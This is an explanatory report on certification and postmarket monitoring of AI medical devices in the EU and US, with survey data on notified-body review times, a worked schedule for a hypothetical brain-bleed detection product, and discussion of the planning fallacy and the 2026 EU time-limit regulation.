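The review of radiology devices gave the public summaries of the 34 products with plans an average score of 5 out of 8. None of the summaries mentioned continuous performance monitoring or fixed triggers for retraining. The confidential plans may contain both, but a hospital choosing a product cannot see them.

Companies also tend not to tell users about changes directly. Of the plans that Dabek and colleagues examined, 74% described how users would learn of changes. Among those, 70% relied on changes to labelling or instructions, 33% on notices in the software, and 18% on release notes; some plans used several methods. Radiologists rarely reopen the instructions for a product they use every day, so most will miss a new threshold announced only there.

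In its guidance on change plans, the FDA asks detailed questions about monitoring, but only of companies that intend to change their models. About 95% of recent AI devices have no change plan, and their models can drift just as far. Slides by Paulsen, an FDA official, cite a 2024 article in which the agency's leaders argue for checking how well AI performs at the sites that use it, but this is not required for most devices.

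There are two different proposals for closing the gap. Coleman (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, proposes extra surveillance for devices whose output is unpredictable and whose errors could seriously harm patients, with the general rules covering the rest. This would spare many harmless products the extra surveillance, but regulators would have to decide what "unpredictable" means. The bleed model, for example, is predictable in that it always gives the same answer to the same scan, but its miss rate at the next hospital to use it is still unknown.

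In an August 2026 paper in *PLOS Digital Health*, Abulibdeh and colleagues focus on hospitals instead. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, they want each health system to keep a list of approved AI tools, check each tool against local standards and track its performance after installation. Hospitals are well placed to track performance because they have both the software's flags and the final diagnoses. A large university hospital can assign someone to compare the two every month, but a small hospital with one radiologist on duty at night probably cannot, and will depend on whatever monitoring the manufacturer has agreed to in its contract.

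## How long certification takes and why it is underestimated

In Europe, a new certificate for a medical device usually takes more than a year from the day the manufacturer and its notified body sign their agreement. The best figures come from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which the European Commission paid for. All 53 notified bodies answered its latest survey, with data up to 28 February 2026. They reported how long a new certificate typically takes them:

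| Time from signed agreement to certificate | Quality system only (47 bodies) | Quality system and product (39 bodies) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 2% | 0% |
| 6 to 12 months | 30% | 8% |
| 13 to 18 months | 62% | 51% |
| 19 to 24 months | 2% | 31% |
| Over 24 months | 4% | 10% |

The middle column is the closer match for the bleed software in class IIb, which needs only a certificate for the quality system. If the notified body insists on class III, the right-hand column applies, where 41% of bodies report times of more than 18 months, compared with 6% in the middle column. Class III would therefore mean a longer wait for the company as well as a clinical investigation.

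These durations leave out the time between application and agreement, which was less than two months for 65% of applications, more than three months for 18%, and more than six months for about 5%. They also leave out all the work before the application.

The percentages are shares of notified bodies, not files, so a body with fifty clients counts as much as one with a thousand. Each body also falls into a single band, which hides its slowest files. An earlier round of the survey, by the Austrian National Public Health Institute, found that only 17 of the 53 bodies had a system that could produce data on certification times, so many of the answers are probably estimates. The survey does not separate software from other devices such as hip implants, or identify products with a trained model. The bleed software might be certified faster than average because it has no materials to test, or more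 slowly because few reviewers know much about trained models.

### Why 15,000 missing certificates are not a queue

By the end of February 2026, manufacturers had filed 32,898 applications under the MDR and notified bodies had issued 18,010 certificates. The difference of nearly 15,000 is not a reliable measure of the backlog. Of the applications, 9,724 were for changes to existing certificates. Notified bodies had refused another 989, and manufacturers had withdrawn some or moved them to a different body. One application can also lead to several certificates.

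Subtracting the changes and refusals from the gap leaves about 4,200 applications. That is probably too low, since some changes may have led to new certificates, and only about 9,700 of the certificates were the first for their device or company. Subtracting those 9,700 from the 22,200 applications that were neither changes nor refusals leaves a gap of 12,500. The number of open files is hard to determine from these figures, and some are waiting for the manufacturer.

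Notified bodies refuse about 3% of applications. Of the reasons they recorded, 30% were that the device fell outside the body's designation, 25% that the application was incomplete, and 16% that the manufacturer had assigned the wrong class or misjudged whether the product was a device. Only 6% were that the body lacked the resources.

Incomplete submissions are much more common than refusals. Only 14 of 52 bodies said that more than half of their submissions arrived complete, down from 19 of 50 in June 2025. "Complete" means only that no documents were missing when the submission arrived, before anyone had read them.

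### American review times

Reviews in the US are much shorter. According to an analysis by the investment bank BTIG (MedTech Dive, 2026), 510(k) clearances in the first half of 2026 took about 156 days on average, roughly a week longer than before. Premarket approvals took nearly 599 days, up from about 402, though a few outliers explain much of the rise.

The FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) separates the agency's time from the applicant's. In the office for neurological devices, 510(k)s from the 2025 fiscal year took 142 days on average, of which the FDA used 77 and the companies used 65 to answer questions. In three other offices, the companies' share ranged from 39% to 50%.

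The FDA's goal is to decide 95% of 510(k)s within 90 days on its own clock, and the neurological office met it. A company that writes "90 days" into its plan is therefore relying on a promise that the agency keeps, and will still be seven weeks short on average. One decision in five took more than 228 days. (The bleed software would go to the radiology office, which has its own averages. The tables don't separate products with a trained model.)

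The newest column in such tables is the most misleading. For fiscal year 2026, the neurological office's average is only 102 days, but the office had decided 104 of 265 submissions by the end of June. The slower submissions were still open and will raise the average once they are decided.

The FDA has a looser goal for De Novo requests, which is to decide 70% of them within 150 days of its own review time. It granted 14 in the first half of 2026, too few for a reliable average. The review of Viz.ai's stroke software took about five months, starting in 2017 and ending in 2018.

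According to MedTech Dive, the FDA and the industry have drafted goals for 2028 to 2032 that would have the average 510(k) take 128 days at first and 112 by the end. The current agreement has similar targets. BTIG's figure of 156 days may not follow the FDA's method of counting, but the gap is large enough that planning a product launch around the new goals would be unwise.

### A schedule for the bleed software

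The schedule below runs from the first specification to the CE marking, in months. The last two rows draw on the EU survey. The others are illustrative, and a company with its own records should use those instead.

| | Task | Starts after | Hopeful | Realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intended purpose, class, first specification | | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Quality system, with a full round of records | 1 | 4 | 9 |
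| 3 | Import, list reordering and display | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 4 | Hospital contracts and delivery of scans | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | Labelling | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | Training, freezing and converting the model | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | Accuracy test, usability test, study of waiting times | 3 and 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | Clinical evaluation and finished file | 2 and 7 | 1 | 3 |
| 9 | Application to signed agreement | 8 | 1 | 2 |
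| 10 | Agreement to certificate and CE marking | 9 | 6 | 16 |

Several tasks run at the same time, so the total time is the length of the longest chain in which each task must wait for the one before it. In both columns, that chain is tasks 1, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10. It takes 17 months in the hopeful column and 42 in the realistic one.

The ordinary software is not on the longest chain. In the realistic column, the three parts without machine learning are ready in month 11, six months before the model. Hiring two more programmers to finish these parts in month 8 would not get the product to hospitals any sooner, but signing the hospital contracts three months earlier would save the full three months. Managers tend to push on the software because they control it, but the longest chain depends mainly on people outside the company, such as hospital lawyers, neuroradiologists and the notified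 body's reviewers.

Each entry in the hopeful column has probably come true for some company, but the hopeful schedule requires all of them to come true for the same company. For the last row, only one notified body in 47 reports a typical time under six months.

The difference can also change what the company has to build. Suppose it starts in January 2027. In the hopeful plan, the product goes on sale by the end of May 2028, two months before the AI Act's duties for devices begin. In the realistic plan, it goes on sale in the middle of 2030 and has to meet those duties. A team that believes the hopeful plan will leave out the automatic logs the Act requires, and may have to add them while a reviewer is reading the file.

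In the US, the company could submit its 510(k) in month 24, once the file is ready. At BTIG's average clearance time, it would receive clearance in about month 29, more than a year before the CE marking. The company would need enough American scans in the test set and a comparison with a predicate device, which the schedule does not include.

### Where the missing months come from

Some plans have a single row for certification containing the notified body's estimate, which is a warning sign that the total time has been underestimated. In the realistic schedule, the 16 months between agreement and certificate are well under half of the total.

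The bleed software began as a research prototype. Suppose it already found 95% of bleeds at the hospital that built it. The product would look nearly finished, even though training and converting the model takes only four of the 42 months. The prototype's score doesn't measure the import, the file or how well the model works at a hospital it has not seen. A company is underestimating the remaining work in this way if its weekly progress report covers only the model's accuracy.

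**Scans.** The test set in the plan comes from five hospitals, and all five have to deliver before the test can start. If each has an 80% chance of being on time, and the delays are independent, the chance that all five are on time is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

The same calculation applies to any five parallel tasks that must all finish on time. Each manager can truthfully report that their task will probably be on time, even though the whole project will probably be late. For an 80% chance overall, each hospital would need a 96% chance. The delays are not quite independent, since one change in data protection rules could hold up all five hospitals. That raises the joint chance above 33%, but it cannot exceed each hospital's own 80% chance.

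The cheapest remedy is to sign up more hospitals than the test needs. With seven contracts, the chance that at least five hospitals deliver on time is about 85%. A company should worry if no contract has been signed after three months, or if the import rejects many scans from the first export.

Certification is often delayed because too few people are available to do the work. Suppose the old radiology reports leave 800 training scans in doubt, and two neuroradiologists each have to read all of them. At five minutes a scan, that takes each reader 67 hours. Both have hospital jobs and can spare six hours a week, so the reading takes 11 weeks, and then a third reader has to settle the disagreements. The optimistic plan allows a month. Shortages inside the company are just as common. If the plan gives the risk file, the clinical evaluation and the supplier audits to one part-time engineer, that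 engineer will have to do them one at a time.

A late change of intended purpose can delay certification. For example, in month 20 a large customer asks whether the software also works for children. Saying yes adds only a few words to the intended purpose, but the company has no children's scans, so it has to go back to task 4. At realistic durations, collecting, labelling, retraining and testing take 19 months, though some of that would go faster the second time. The company could also launch for adults and add children later. There are usually early signs of this sort of change, when the specification, the investor presentation and the sales manager each describe the patients differently.

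Reconstructing records at the end takes longer than keeping them as the work is done, and the quality system also has to run for a while before the audit. A plan that leaves documentation to the last month before submission therefore starts it too late.

In the survey round with data to December 2025, 48 of 52 notified bodies said that manufacturers ask to postpone submitting their technical documentation, and 20 of those 48 said this happened with more than half of files. Nearly all of the 48 said it disrupted their own schedules. A manufacturer that gives up its slot may have to wait for the reviewer to be free again. To check whether a draft file is ready, a manufacturer can ask somebody outside the project to find the evidence behind one requirement. If that takes a whole afternoon, the file isn't ready.

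The reviewer's rounds of questions also add time. If the company needs six weeks to answer each list and the reviewer needs four weeks to read the answers, three rounds take 30 weeks, about seven months. The survey's 13 to 18 months include such rounds, so a company that answers quickly can finish sooner than average. Many can't, because the engineers who wrote the documents moved to the next product on the day of submission. A project plan that gives them no hours for questions after that date will cause delays.

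### The planning fallacy

People underestimate how long their own work will take even when they know that similar work ran late before. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy in 1979. In an experiment published in 1994, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average but took 56, and only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted. When asked how long the work would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could, they answered 49 days on average, which was still a week less than the actual average.

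In a later study, students named a date by which they were 99% sure they would finish an academic project, and fewer than half finished by then.

In the 1994 paper, students who spoke their thoughts aloud while predicting talked mostly about the steps ahead and hardly ever about earlier projects. When the researchers made students recall past projects and connect them with the current one, their predictions were no longer too optimistic on average. Outside observers predicting how long somebody else would take tended to overestimate the time.

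Kahneman later described working on a team that was writing a school curriculum. Its members estimated that they needed between 18 and 30 months. He then asked one of them, an expert on curricula, how similar teams had done. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known this when giving an estimate in the same range as everyone else's. The team carried on and finished after eight years.

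In reference-class forecasting, the planner finds a group of similar finished projects, looks at how long they took, and starts from that distribution. The planner then adjusts for what is special about the new project, but only for reasons backed by some evidence. Bent Flyvbjerg and others have applied the method to public construction. Their 2004 guidance for the British transport ministry suggested adding 40% to the estimated cost of a rail project for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance.

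For the bleed software, comparison with a reference class works best for the last row of the schedule. The reference class is the 47 bodies that issue quality-system certificates, 44 of which report typical times of 18 months or less. A cautious company would plan for 18 months rather than the 16 in the realistic column, and would shorten that only if its own notified body could show faster results for similar software. The earlier rows have no public reference class, but the company can make a small one from its own completed tasks. If the first three tasks took twice as long as planned, it should double the remaining estimates too, however good the reasons for the delays.

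There is little direct evidence that companies underestimate how long certification takes. Notified bodies and the FDA publish how long reviews took, but hardly anyone publishes the dates companies had planned for. The argument that companies fall for the planning fallacy is a good one, but it rests on analogies with students' theses and railway lines, and on anecdotes from consultants, who earn money from late projects. Some short plans may also be deliberate. A founder who needs money from investors may know that 17 months is unlikely and write it down anyway, and a better forecasting method won't correct that.

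### Who is to blame

Manufacturers say the notified bodies are slow and unpredictable. MedTech Europe's *New EU rules* (2026) describes a system long criticised for inconsistency and administrative burden. InnoScot Health's *MDR and IVDR revision should mean much-needed simplification* (2026) attributes the backlogs to a shortage of notified bodies and mentions differing interpretations across countries.

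Notified bodies were once in short supply, but they no longer are. There were 39 in March 2023 and there are 53 today, and 48 of the 52 that work under the MDR accept new clients. The complaint that they are inconsistent is much better supported, because the European Commission agrees with it. The Commission's reasons for its 2026 regulation on notified bodies include review times that vary widely, often without a clear rationale, and quotations that give manufacturers no reliable idea of the cost.

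Notified bodies attribute the long certification times to incomplete files. Their association, Team-NB, says that 65% of MDR files lack at least half of the required information (Eglovitch, 2026, *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*). That figure is surprisingly high, and it may be a garbled version of a different one, the share of notified bodies that receive mostly incomplete files, which was 73% in the EU survey. Either figure would mean that incomplete files are common.

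If thousands of manufacturers submit incomplete applications year after year, unclear instructions are probably part of the cause, not just carelessness. Notified bodies decide what counts as a complete application, and about 90% of their clients are small or medium-sized companies.

Notified bodies also complain that they have too little work. Team-NB reports that in 2025 the bodies cut internal assessment staff by 8% and subcontractors by 21% as submissions fell. It expects the decline to last until lawmakers vote on the revision of the MDR, and warns that some bodies may have to close. Many manufacturers seem to be waiting for easier rules.

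The EU survey, which covers every notified body, found that internal assessors increased by 4% in the second half of 2025, while outside contractors fell by 11%. The cuts may have come mainly in the first half, or at Team-NB's members. The total number of certificates under the MDR and the equivalent law for laboratory tests doubled in 2024 and grew by 45% in 2025, but the number added each year fell only from roughly 5,600 to 5,200.

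A new assessor needs 12 to 18 months of training, according to Team-NB. If manufacturers all come back once the revision has passed, notified bodies will not have enough staff to handle their applications. Today's spare capacity may be gone for a company applying in 2028 or 2029.

### Lawmakers miss their dates too

The EU passed the MDR in 2017 with a three-year transition period, and has since moved the deadline for software three times. Under the old law, many makers of medical software could put their product in class I and declare its conformity themselves. Rule 11 of the MDR moved most of these products into classes that need a notified body, with a deadline of May 2020. In December 2019 the EU corrected the text and extended their deadline to May 2024. In April 2020, during the pandemic, it postponed the start of the whole regulation by a year. In March 2023 it extended the deadline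 for these products to the end of 2028, provided their makers had applied by May 2024. Devices in the highest class got until the end of 2027.

By the end of October 2022, 19 months before the original transition deadline, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates, which made the 2023 extension hard to avoid. Simmons & Simmons' *EU proposes overhaul of MDR & IVDR* (2026) attributes the longer transition periods to these certification bottlenecks.

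Extensions keep devices that hospitals rely on available, but they also reward companies that waited. In December 2025, 22 of 52 notified bodies said that fewer than a quarter of their clients with old certificates had moved all intended devices to the MDR. None said that all their clients had. Many of these files will arrive or finish in 2027 and 2028, and the maker of the bleed software will be competing with those clients for reviewers. It gets no transition period because its product was never on the market under the old law.

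The revision of the MDR is also late. In March 2026, Simmons & Simmons expected its adoption by the summer, but gave a range that extended to the third quarter of 2027. Redacción Médica reported that Parliament had still not voted in late November. The firm's summer date was wrong but its range still held, which is a good argument for using ranges in plans. The second edition of IEC 62304 has also slipped by years.

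### Time limits for notified bodies

One reform did pass in 2026. The European Commission had published a draft on 12 December 2025 and adopted the final regulation on 4 May 2026. It sets maximum times for each stage of a review:

| Stage | Maximum | Times the notified body may stop the clock for questions |
|---|---|---|
| Complete application to signed contract | 30 days | 1 |
| Audit of the quality system | 120 days | 4 |
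| Review of the technical documentation | 90 days | 4 |
| Decision and certificate | 20 days | 1 |

On the route that most manufacturers use, the audit and the file review have to run in parallel, so the whole procedure takes at most 170 days without pauses. That is less than six months, while most notified bodies report 13 to 18 months today.

Every list of questions can stop the clock, though, and the regulation does not limit how long a stop may last, so the notified body and the manufacturer agree on the length each time. Suppose the file review is the slower of the two parallel stages and uses all four stops. If the company takes 45 days to answer each time, getting from contract to certificate takes 90 + 4 × 45 + 20 = 290 days, or nine and a half months. If it takes 90 days, the total is 470 days, more than 15 months, which is how long certification takes now. The limits will therefore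 mostly help companies that answer quickly. That seems fair, and it will make a well-prepared file more valuable.

The most useful rule may be a less prominent one, under which the audit and file review start the day after the manufacturer and its notified body sign the contract, unless they agree otherwise. At present, a file can wait months for a reviewer. But a small company that badly wants a certificate will find it hard to refuse if its notified body suggests a later start.

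Notified bodies will no longer be able to refuse a certificate solely because the time or the clock stops have run out. That removes one risk for companies whose notified body allows only three rounds of questions. A notified body will also have to give an estimated timeline in its quotation and warn the manufacturer before costs rise by more than 10%.

The limits also cover approval of substantial changes, such as supporting another manufacturer's scanners. The notified body has 30 days to decide whether it needs to look further, 90 days to do so and 20 days to issue the paperwork. That is up to 140 days, not counting up to five pauses for questions and one at the end to check the certificate. This is still slow for a company hoping to update its model twice a year.

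These time limits do not apply to agreements signed before 25 February 2027. Manufacturers with old certificates had to sign theirs by September 2024 to benefit from the longer transition, so most of their files are not covered. From 2027, a notified body that is short of reviewers will have deadlines for its new clients but not for many of its old ones, and may well put the new clients first. That would help the maker of the bleed software at the expense of many manufacturers with older agreements. The regulation sets no penalty for missing a limit, so enforcement depends on the national authorities that supervise the notified bodies.

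Starting in 2028, every notified body must publish by 30 April each year how long its reviews took in the previous year and what they cost. Most of them will first have to build a system to measure this. Companies will then be able to plan with actual durations for each body instead of the ranges in a survey, but they will still have to estimate how long it will take to collect their own scans.
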